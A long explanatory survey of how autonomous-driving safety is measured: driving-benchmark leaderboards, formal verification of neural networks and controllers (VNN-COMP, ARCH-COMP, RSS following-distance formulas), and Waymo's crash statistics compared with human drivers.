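|---|---|---|
| Displacement error | 7 | −0.36 |
| PDM score | 8 | 0.90 |
| Ego progress alone | 8 | 0.83 |
| Collision measure alone | 8 | 0.45 |

Lower displacement error is better, so if it predicted driving performance perfectly, ρ would be −1. The reported −0.36 is not statistically significant, and the figures in the study's table give about −0.14. Either way, displacement error is a very weak predictor of which of these models drives well.

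The PDM score does much better, with one clear exception. *SafeDrive* (2026) presents a model that estimates which road users pose a risk and when. The model ranks third of the eight on NAVSIM, with 91.6, but fifth on Bench2Drive, with 66.77, even though it has the best results for collisions, drivable area and time to collision. Wang and colleagues argue that SafeDrive is too cautious. Driving slightly too slowly has little effect on the score over four seconds, but over a whole route the car may miss a green light, fall behind, collect penalties for slowness and run out of time.

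The data don't support this explanation well. Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 both overtake SafeDrive in the closed-loop ranking, yet they make less progress on NAVSIM (81.8 and 82.3, against SafeDrive's 84.3). The comparison also uses the Bench2Drive protocol, which excludes slowness from the driving score. A cautious model can also score well. On a related set of 48 routes in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (2026), SparseDriveV2 had the lowest efficiency and the highest driving score of the models tested. SafeDrive trails Hydra-NeXt by 7 points, and repeated runs of one model vary by about 5, so chance may account for part of SafeDrive's drop.

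Eight models are too few to estimate these correlations precisely. A rough 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.90, from 0.3 to 0.97 for ego progress, and from −0.4 to 0.9 for collisions, so the study can't establish that progress is a better predictor than collisions. Removing one model, SafeDrive, raises the collision correlation from 0.45 to about 0.67. Wang and colleagues found that multiplying just the collision, drivable-area and progress measures predicts the ranking as well as the full PDM score does, but many formulas would do the same with so few models.

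The eight also come from published tables, so they include only models whose developers chose to report both benchmarks. They differ in size and sensors, and most of their closed-loop scores probably come from a single run. NAVSIM entrants train on real recordings and Bench2Drive entrants on simulated ones, so each model name usually refers to two separately trained networks. The correlation is therefore evidence that designs which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on the other, but weaker evidence that a particular trained network with a high NAVSIM score would drive well.

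Open-loop results may be more useful within one company. Waymo researchers found that as they scaled up a single family of models, open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together predictably. A developer could therefore use open-loop error to compare versions of its own model. But the relationship did not hold across different designs, and public leaderboards compare different designs.

### How much room is left at the top

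Early models such as UniAD and VAD scored in the 40s on Bench2Drive. The highest score in the October 2026 comparison in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* was 94.70, from TFv6, which uses cameras and lidar. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues got 94.47 when they ran the released version of TFv6. In their tests, PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that receives the true state of traffic from the simulator, scored 96.59. The public *Bench2Drive* leaderboard has AlignDrive in first place with 89.07, so it doesn't include the best published results.

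The driving score is close to saturated, but the success rate has more room to improve. TFv6 succeeded on 82.1% of routes in the published results and 85.9% in the rerun. Developers can train models for the situations on these routes, and models did much worse in CARLA when Gerstenecker and colleagues added unfamiliar objects.

On NAVSIM's standard test, the best models score close to the human driver. The highest PDM score that Wang and colleagues collected was 93.5, from DriveSuprim, while *TerraTransfer++* (2026) gives 94.8 for the human. On version 2 of the score, SparseDriveV2 has 90.1 and the human 90.3, according to *SparseWAM* (2026). In DriveSuprim's total, a higher score than the human's for progress (91.3 against 87.5) makes up for much of a lower score for avoiding collisions (98.6 against 100).

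Some developers now train models directly on the test's scoring formula. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes methods that use the PDM score as a reward, and lists benchmark saturation among the field's problems. A model trained this way may learn to drive better, but it may also learn faults that the formula doesn't penalize.

The navhard test is further from saturation. One model's score in *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* rose from 31.9 to 38.0 when its developers replaced the part that chooses its speed, and larger models score higher. The modified model had far fewer collisions in the follow-up scenes, but it made less progress and its score on one comfort measure halved. The total score alone doesn't show these losses, though most people would probably accept them in exchange for fewer collisions.

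### What the leaderboards leave out

Commercial robotaxis are largely missing from the public leaderboards. Guan and colleagues left proprietary systems out of their survey when there was too little technical detail to compare them, and companies have little reason to publish a score. *Lao Siji* (2026) does test a consumer driver-assistance system, the shipped version of openpilot, on NAVSIM and three closed-loop benchmarks. Openpilot is open-source software that people install in their own cars. It has no input for a route, so the researchers passed navigation commands to it as if the driver wanted to turn. A low score could partly reflect that workaround.

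Rare events are missing mostly because the tests are small. NAVSIM's 12,146 four-second scenes add up to about 13.5 hours of driving, which is too little to check a target such as one accident per million hours, even if the model makes no mistakes. Bench2Drive and WOD-E2E deliberately include unusual situations, which makes them better at finding weaknesses. But they don't measure how often a car would meet those situations, so their scores can't be turned into accident rates either.

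The standard scores also don't reflect hardware problems. In the tests, sensors don't fail or get covered in mud, and CARLA can pause the traffic while the model computes its next action. Hydra-NeXt took 528 milliseconds per decision on a high-end graphics card, even after its developers sped it up. At 54 km/h, a real car would travel nearly 8 m in that time, but the delay doesn't lower the model's score in a simulator that waits for each decision.

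None of these leaderboards has a pass mark for safety. Matching the human's total on NAVSIM wouldn't be one, because a model can offset collisions with progress. DriveSuprim's 98.6 means that it caused a collision in at least 1.4% of scenes, or about 170, which would be roughly one every five minutes over 13.5 hours. A real car with this software would probably crash far less often, because it would revise its plan several times a second, other drivers would try to avoid it, and it would meet more of the easy scenes that NAVSIM's designers filtered out. Nobody can calculate the real crash rate from the leaderboard.

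## What can formal verification settle?

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a system meets a requirement for every input in a stated set. It can therefore cover situations that nobody has tried, whereas a leaderboard score measures how a model drove in a sample of situations. Suppose a car travelling at up to 12 m/s must be able to stop within 13 m. A tester can try a few speeds, such as 4, 8 and 12 m/s, but an engineer who assumes that the car brakes at 6 m/s² can prove the requirement for every speed in the range, because the stopping distance is $v^2/12$, which never exceeds 12 m.

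The proof concerns a model of the car. On a wet road where the car brakes at only 4 m/s², it needs 18 m to stop. The proof is still mathematically correct, but its braking assumption is false. Leahy and colleagues point out that for many complex systems, engineers can formally verify only a model, not the system itself. They still need measurements to show that the model is close enough to the real system.

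### Proving a property of two neurons

A neural network has no stopping-distance formula, but it does consist of simple calculations. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), neurons that pass on a positive number and replace a negative one with 0. Take a network with one input $x$, between −1 and 1, and two such neurons:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\,x), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\,2x-1), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2.$$

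The output $y$ must never exceed 0.6. A tester who tries $x = -1$, 0 and 1 gets an output of 0 each time. The same tests would also pass if the limit were 0.4, even though the network exceeds that limit at $x = 0.5$, where $y$ is 0.5.

Verification tools start with bound propagation, which computes the range of each neuron's output, layer by layer. Here both neurons lie between 0 and 1, so $y$ is at most $1 - 0 = 1$. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the requirement, because it combines the highest $h_1$, which occurs at $x = 1$, with the lowest $h_2$, although $h_2$ is also 1 at that point.

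Better tools bound each neuron by a straight line in $x$, which keeps track of the fact that both neurons depend on the same input. Over the whole range, $h_1 \le (x+1)/2$ and $h_2 \ge (2x-1)/4$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$y \le \frac{x+1}{2} - \frac{2x-1}{4} = 0.75,$$

which is tighter but still above 0.6.

The tool then uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into easier cases. It can split at $x = 0$, where the first neuron switches on. For $x \le 0$, both neurons output 0, so $y = 0$. For $x \ge 0$, $h_1$ is exactly $x$, and the line $h_2 \ge (2x-1)/2$ gives $y \le 0.5$. Both cases stay below 0.6, so the requirement holds for every input in the range. If one case had failed, the tool would have kept splitting it until it proved the requirement, found a counterexample or ran out of time.

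In the worst case, each extra neuron doubles the number of cases. A network with 300 neurons could have $2^{300}$ cases, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The method is practical only when good bounds let a tool settle most cases without splitting them further.

### ACAS Xu and the annual competition

The best-known shared problems in this field come from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It uses 45 small neural networks, each with 300 neurons, five inputs describing the positions and motion of two aircraft, and five outputs for turn advisories. Researchers defined ten properties and checked four of them on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, which makes 186 problems. Their first runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 with a limit of 116 seconds per problem, proving 139 properties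 and finding counterexamples to 47.

These results come from VNN-COMP, which researchers have held every year since 2020. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each problem consists of a network in the ONNX file format, a property in the VNN-LIB format and a time limit. Entrants submit their tools, and the organisers run them on cloud computers of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and "unknown" scores 0. The organisers then scale the points on each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. The main track had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 problems, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

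| Tool | Score | Problems solved | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| ACT (10th) | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| SobolBox (12th) | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |

Two developers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, and it finished ahead of tools that had been in development for years.

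The largest network had 138 million parameters, about 10,000 times as many as an ACAS Xu network, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties set for it. However, each property concerned small changes to one photograph, in some cases to a single pixel. On a benchmark of 60 deliberately hard problems about image classifiers, the same tool solved 38.

Entrants also propose and vote on the benchmarks, which could favour a team that proposes many. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24, one of them jointly. Its total score on those seven was slightly lower than Vibecheck's, so its choice of problems doesn't explain its win.

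### Unsound tools and disputed answers

The heavy penalty for wrong answers is meant to discourage unsound tools, which can report a proof of something false. On a sentence-classification benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers out of 1,080, but its 86 penalties left it with 9,630 − 12,900 = −3,270 points and a benchmark score of 0. Bright solved 937 without a penalty and scored 86.8. Such a heavy penalty seems right for tools that people might use to approve safety-critical software. But the organisers also count a missing or invalid counterexample as a wrong answer, although this is a much less dangerous mistake. Agate, which came last, had 955 penalties, and its developer attributes its poor result partly to a bug in how it wrote counterexamples.

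The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no similar check for a proof. The tool SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports that the property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer describes such answers as unsound, but it still earned full points for 204 of them because no other tool produced a counterexample.

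The same gap makes one result hard to judge. ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems about vision transformers, a newer type of image network, while the next best tool reported 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it received ten penalties on other benchmarks. The designers of the vision transformer benchmark had also removed most problems with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore not expose unsound tools. Discarding ACT's 200 answers would not change the final order of the tools.

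One remedy is to plant errors in the test networks. *SoundnessBench* (2024) uses 26 networks trained to give wrong outputs at 206 chosen points and correct ones at most others, so that ordinary searches would miss the errors. It exposed real bugs in three tools, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and Marabou. Another is to make tools write out their proofs for a separate program to check. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues present such a program, and prove it sound, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*. The VNN-COMP organisers hope to require proofs eventually.

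Even counterexamples can be ambiguous, because computers round numbers. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, found that the same counterexample could give different outputs on different hardware. They therefore published two sets of results, one with no tolerance for rounding and one with a tolerance of one millionth. NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth in the first set, and they swapped places in the second.

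If the check on counterexamples allows some tolerance, one tool could prove a property and another refute it, and both would be right under the rules. In the two-neuron example, $y$ never exceeds 0.5, but such a check could accept $x = 0.5$ as a counterexample. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They still gave full points for a counterexample whose output fell short of a violation by up to 0.0001, but no longer used such a counterexample to penalise a tool that had reported a proof.

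Contradictory answers can therefore both earn points, and this appears to have happened. On a benchmark of 50 adaptive cruise control problems, α,β-CROWN got credit for proving 34 and Vibecheck for refuting 17. These total 51, so at least one property counted as both true and false.

Rounding also makes the network in a proof differ from the software in a car. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) argues that existing network verifiers can't certify that the running code is free of faults. It offers 912 test problems, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters, for tools that examine the code itself. The file formats have also been imprecise. Version 1 of VNN-LIB, the language for stating properties, had no precise grammar, so tools differed slightly in what they accepted. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) gives the language exact rules and meanings, but ONNX, the format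 for the networks, still has no formal definition of what its operations mean.

### A controller in a loop with a physical model

Proving a property of a neural network alone doesn't show what happens when the network controls a car, because the car's motion changes the network's next input. Reachability analysis deals with this by calculating a set that contains every state the system could reach. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a shared set of problems for this kind of analysis, including adaptive cruise control. Two cars start 79 to 100 m apart at about 30 m/s, and the lead car begins to slow at roughly 2 m/s². A network with five layers of 20 neurons controls the following car's acceleration. A tool can check whether the following car keeps a distance of at least 10 m plus 1.4 s of travel, or about 52 m at its starting speed, for 5 s.

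1. It starts with the set of all permitted positions and speeds.
2. It bounds the network's output over that set, as in the two-neuron example.
3. It uses the equations of motion to find a set containing every state the cars could reach in the next 0.1 s.
4. It checks that no state in the new set breaks the distance rule.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has covered all 5 s, which takes 50 rounds.

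All four participating tools proved this property in 0.1 to 3.2 seconds. The proof covers every starting state in the set, but only for a lead car that slows gently. It does not guarantee the property if the lead car makes an emergency stop.

The calculated set is usually larger than the true one, because tools replace complicated shapes with simpler ones. The excess can grow with every round until the set includes unsafe states that the system would never reach. In a spacecraft-docking problem, simulations looked stable, but CORA's calculated set "explodes over time", and no tool has solved the problem as stated. The CartPole problem, which involves balancing a pole on a cart, needs 500 rounds. CORA's tick for this problem in the results has an asterisk because its developers shrank the range of each of the four starting values to 40% of its original width, leaving $0.4^4$, or about 2.6%,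 of the original starting set.

Small changes to the model can also reverse a verdict. Three tools proved that a controller steadies a pendulum when it updates its output every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, handles only controllers that update continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum violates the requirement. For one starting rate of descent in VerticalCAS, an aircraft problem, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft avoids a near-collision if the pilot always picks the middle of the permitted accelerations. Both found a violation if the pilot always picks the worst one.

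None of the controllers has more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers. The 2026 event reused the previous year's 12 problems, and the four tools solved essentially the same ones as the year before, although JuliaReach became much faster on several. Training controllers differently may help more than faster tools. CORA took 412 seconds to verify a robot's standard navigation controller, but 2.3 seconds to verify one trained on sets of states instead of single points.

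### Why comparison took hold here

A VNN-COMP problem consists of two files and a time limit. Every tool gets the same network and the same yes-or-no question about it. The evaluation doesn't require agreement on how realistic the traffic is or how many points to deduct for running a red light. When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must produce an input that anyone can run through the network to check.

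Incentives probably matter too. Most entrants are university groups, which, unlike carmakers, benefit from publishing a result even if they don't win. If their verifier times out, they can work on that problem in their next paper.

Comparison becomes harder when the problem includes a physical model. ARCH-COMP has no ranking and no standard file format. Participants get the equations of motion as program code and the requirements as plain text, and tools may solve slightly different problems under the same name, as the pendulum shows. Sasaki and colleagues suggest a common format like VNN-LIB, which could remove that ambiguity but would not show whether the equations describe a real vehicle.

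### Why it has not carried over to whole vehicles

To prove that a car brakes for every pedestrian, an engineer would first have to define the set of all camera images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a definition, which is why developers train networks for the task. Researchers instead try to prove a narrower property, that small changes to every pixel of one correctly labelled image cannot change its label.

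Even robustness to small changes in pixel brightness is often false or hard to prove. One VNN-COMP benchmark has 45 problems about networks that recognise German traffic signs. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36 of them, and no tool proved robustness in any. Networks can be trained to resist such changes, but this lowers their accuracy. One classifier in the competition labels 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range. A network of the same design, trained to withstand changes of 8/255, labels 57.2% correctly, and 35.5% could be certified. A pedestrian's dark coat, or a van hiding half of the pedestrian, changes the image far more than these limits allow.

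Another perception benchmark uses a generator network to draw small images of a vehicle at a chosen distance ahead, with four more inputs that vary the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the tools check whether the estimate stays close to the chosen value. This property is much closer to what a driver needs than one about pixels. The two best tools proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12. But a proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so it depends on the generator just as a simulated test depends on the simulator.

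The environment is just as hard to specify. Leahy and colleagues note that designers can't model what they don't know about and have to rely on their expectations of what could happen. A monitor can check some assumptions while the car drives, and might detect that the brakes have become weaker than the proof assumed. But Leahy and colleagues point out that it can't by itself decide whether the car should brake earlier, avoid certain roads or stop altogether.

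For now, proofs are most useful for parts of a vehicle with a clear input and requirement, such as a planner that receives a list of objects. Even for those parts, someone has to define safe driving.

### Specifying a safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed one definition in 2017. Their Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) gives formulas for common rules of careful driving, such as keeping a safe distance, not cutting in recklessly, and taking care where the view is blocked. If a situation becomes dangerous under the formulas, the car must respond in a prescribed way, such as by braking. The aim is to prove that a car that follows the rules never causes a collision, and that no collisions occur if everyone follows them.

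For one car behind another, RSS assumes that the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it plausibly could. The rear car keeps accelerating during its response time, then brakes at a rate it can guarantee. The minimum safe gap is

$$d = v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f},$$

or zero if this comes out negative. Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ the rear car's acceleration during it, $b_r$ the rear car's braking and $b_f$ the front car's.

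Suppose one car follows another, both at 20 m/s. The rear car takes 1 s to respond and may accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time, while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response, the rear car covers 21 m and reaches 22 m/s. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 60.5 m to stop. The front car stops in 25 m, so the gap must be at least 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 m. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead, the required gap is 36.3 m. A gap of 45 m is therefore unsafe under the 4 m/s² assumption but safe under the 6 m/s² assumption.

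Larger gaps have a drawback on busy roads. Other drivers would keep moving into a gap of 56.5 m, which is 2.8 s of travel at this speed. Even that gap is too short if the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, because the rear car then needs the full 81.5 m. RSS also assumes that the measured positions and speeds are correct. If perception places the front car 10 m too far away, a gap that is 10 m too short will satisfy the formula.

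RSS does have a practical advantage over most of the methods in this section because it doesn't depend on how the planner works. A developer can use the rule to override a learned planner whenever the gap becomes too small, without proving anything about the planner's millions of parameters.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists what a safety model for automated driving has to assume about other road users in common situations, such as how hard the car ahead might brake and how long another driver might take to respond. It doesn't prescribe the values. One company could assume that its own car brakes at 4 m/s² and another could assume 6 m/s², and both could follow the standard and prove that their cars keep a safe distance. Comparing the two proofs would require common values, like those some regulators have set for reference driver models. Measurements of real braking can narrow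 the range, but someone also has to decide how rare a failure must be before a model may ignore it.

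## What can road mileage and crash rates show?

Crash statistics come from real cars in real traffic, so they don't depend on a simulator or on assumptions about braking. A researcher divides a fleet's crashes by its mileage and compares the result with the rate for human drivers. But fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive an enormous distance before its record is good evidence of its fatal crash rate. A fair human rate for comparison is also hard to work out.

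### The mileage behind a claim about deaths

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far driverless cars would have to go to show that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers do. The American rate in 2013 was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Suppose a driverless fleet has exactly this rate, so that its chance $F$ of a death in any one mile is $1.09 \times 10^{-8}$. Its chance of driving $n$ miles without a death is then $(1-F)^n$. A developer who wants 95% confidence that its own fleet does better needs a clean record so long that a fleet at the human rate would achieve it only 5% of the time:

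$$(1-F)^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-F)} \approx 275\ \text{million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover this distance. A single death during that driving would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the distances for more demanding claims and for less serious events, all at 95% confidence.

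| Claim | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

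The human rate also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and may keep changing as cars improve. The blog Driverless Future argues that the calculation should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, because the number of deaths in a crash depends on much besides the driver. By its figures, there were about 8% fewer fatal crashes than deaths, which would raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 300 million. But a fleet operator counts how many of its own vehicles are in crashes, and many fatal crashes involve two vehicles, so counting human-driven vehicles the same way would lower the requirement again.

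### Why a software update complicates the total

The calculation assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but developers keep changing the software. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models* (2017) noted that the newest versions of Google's and Tesla's software had not driven all the miles that the companies cited.

Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles with 150 injury crashes, or 0.60 per million miles. An update then doubles the rate, and the fleet has 24 injury crashes in its next 20 million miles. The rate over all 270 million miles rises only to 0.64. An analyst who looked at the last 20 million miles separately would notice the change, but that distance is far too short to show whether the death rate had also doubled.

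Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, pools all its driverless miles across software versions. It argues that recent miles make up most of the total, that splitting them would weaken the statistics, and that it checks each new version separately before release. Pooling is reasonable for estimating how the service has performed so far, but it gives weaker evidence about future versions.

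Some researchers have tried a more modest approach, asking how much crash-free driving adds to the confidence that engineers already have from design and testing. One of them describes it in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a system-safety mailing list. The group later extended the method to cover changes to the car or its use. Strong claims remain hard to prove, and the result depends heavily on how much confidence was justified at the start.

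### Waymo's first 271 million driverless miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with the crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts and intervals below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and reductions, assuming the human rate is exact, so they may differ slightly from Waymo's own.

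| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 for the benchmark, and those 88 make up nearly half of all Waymo's injury crashes. Injury crashes with pedestrians were 93% below the benchmark, and those with cyclists were 86% below it.

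The serious-injury result is less certain than its interval suggests. Waymo counts a serious injury only if a police report confirms it, and marks a case as unknown if it can't get the report in time. If three more cases turned out to be serious, the reduction would drop from 95% to 90%, which would still be a large improvement.

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Even with no deaths, its 271.3 million miles would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have only about a 55% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. It would need about 580 million miles to have a better than 80% chance of demonstrating its advantage.

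Waymo offers other reasons to expect fewer deaths. Its cars avoid speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are leading causes of fatal crashes. The company also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This makes a lower death rate plausible, but the crash results depend on the simulation's accuracy, and the software's most common fatal mistakes may differ from those of human drivers.

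### How the choice of human benchmark moves the result

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from crashes that police recorded in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury crash rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be 2.57 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction relative to it would be 74% instead of 82%.

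The benchmark's location affects the comparison even more. The benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's rate in San Francisco is 0.67, which is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix benchmark.

Comparing crash rates without accounting for road type can make a safer vehicle look more dangerous. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, and drive the same number of miles on each, for an average of 2.5. A robotaxi that drives only on city streets and has three injury crashes per million miles would have a rate 20% above the human average, but 25% below the human rate on city streets.

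Minor crashes can distort a comparison too, because federal rules have required driverless-car companies to report contacts that a human driver would ignore. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that a study by Kusano and colleagues found 80% fewer injury crashes but only 55% fewer police-reported ones over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles. Counting only crashes above a severity threshold doesn't fully solve this, because a robotaxi may need a tow truck after a light impact that damages a sensor, while an ordinary car usually needs one only after a bad crash.

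Analysts also have to count the same thing for autonomous fleets and human drivers. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's crash rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look nearly 80% worse if analysts compared it with the human rate of 1.9 crashes.

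Comparing crash rates that differ in several ways could hide nearly all of Waymo's advantage. Waymo's rate of 0.67 per million miles is only 12% lower than Kalra and Paddock's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, or 0.77 per million. But Kalra and Paddock's figure is from 2013, counts injured people instead of crashed vehicles, covers every kind of American road and leaves out unreported injuries.

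Waymo counts every crash, whoever was at fault. A company could count only the crashes its cars caused, but it would then have to apply the same rule to human drivers. Suppose Waymo's cars had caused 40 of their 183 injury crashes, and human drivers had caused half of their 1,024. The reduction in crashes caused would be 92%, but comparing the 40 with all 1,024 would give a misleading 96%.

Insurance claims come closer to measuring fault, because liability insurance pays when the insured party is responsible. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of liability claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers overall, and 90% lower than for humans in new cars with modern driver assistance. This is evidence that the age of ordinary cars doesn't explain Waymo's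 advantage, although the insurer Swiss Re did the study with Waymo.

Comparisons with sober, attentive drivers or with taxi drivers would be harder, because researchers would need to know how many miles each group drives. Waymo points out that public mileage data don't count these groups separately.

### The RAVE checklist

Experts from industry, insurance and universities met in Washington in January 2024 to discuss such comparisons. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024) lists the fifteen recommendations that resulted. RAVE stands for Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation.

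| Group | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Quality and validity | Match the crash and mileage data for the two groups. Aim for accuracy, but underestimate the ADS's safety when in doubt. Prefer outcomes that can be measured directly. Consider transforming the data where these fall short. Quantify uncertainty. |
| Transparency | Cite all data sources. Describe the make-up of both datasets. Describe the deployment. Document each step of the analysis. State the limitations. |
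| Interpretation | Build on earlier research and justify the scope. Ask a clear, specific question. Keep conclusions within what the study's design supports. Be careful when applying findings about minor crashes to severe ones. Give rates as crashes per mile. |

The last recommendation matters because miles per crash can mislead. For example, one system might drive a million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and another 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both beat their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

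Seven of the fifteen authors worked for Waymo, Cruise or Torc, which developed driverless vehicles, but the advice to underestimate safety when in doubt runs against those companies' interests. Waymo designs its own comparison to follow the checklist, and reports that work is under way to turn the checklist into an international standard.

A standard like this would make studies easier to check, but it wouldn't make their results comparable. The checklist doesn't specify which outcome to use, how to correct for unreported crashes or which human drivers to use as the comparison group, so two careful teams could follow all fifteen recommendations and report different crash reductions for the same fleet.

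### Independent checks and criticism

The best outside check is from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, whose *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes a study of crashes from 2021 to 2024. Researchers went through driverless-car companies' reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary person would probably have reported to the police, rather than adding unreported crashes to the human figure. Of 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged, only 22% qualified. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of the qualifying crashes in about 50 million miles.

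This was 68% below the human rate, and the count of 64 implies a 95% interval of about 59% to 75%. Injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure. Results varied by city, at 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there was little data. Waymo's own page gives a 90% reduction for San Francisco, but that figure covers only injury crashes, and Waymo's benchmark adjusts for unreported injuries and for the busy districts where its cars drive most.

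Although its method is independent of Waymo's, the IIHS study relies on crash reports that the companies filed and mileage that Waymo published voluntarily. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so IIHS couldn't calculate their crash rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares the mix of crash types instead, which needs no mileage and covers every company that files reports. The mix doesn't show how often crashes happen, so a company could match human drivers on it and still have ten times their crash rate.

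Some writers aren't persuaded by the averages. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*, Zipper (2026) answers that we don't know. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) accepts that comparisons per mile are stronger evidence than raw incident counts, but warns that dividing by mileage doesn't alone account for geography, road type or operating conditions. Waymo adjusts for some of these factors but can't yet adjust for time of day, because its source for human mileage gives only annual averages.

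Miller, who writes the newsletter Changing Lanes, quotes and rejects a finding by Impact NYC that Waymo has fewer injury crashes than New York's taxis and other for-hire cars, but a significantly higher rate of crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The finding is also hard to reconcile with Waymo's count of about three such crashes in 271 million miles. For Waymo's rate to be significantly higher, the New York fleet's rate would have to be below about 0.23 per 100 million miles, roughly a fifth of the 2013 national rate for deaths alone. Impact NYC may have counted injuries that no police report had confirmed, in which case it and Waymo define a serious injury differently.

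Others object to any such use of statistics. Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, quotes the argument that a company testing a cancer drug couldn't avoid regulation by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. Waymo answers that it uses a safety case to decide before release whether its cars are safe enough, and that the crash comparison isn't meant to establish this. Schneier finds both sides' arguments compelling. The drug comparison is a good reason to require evidence before deployment, but it doesn't cast doubt on the 82% figure.

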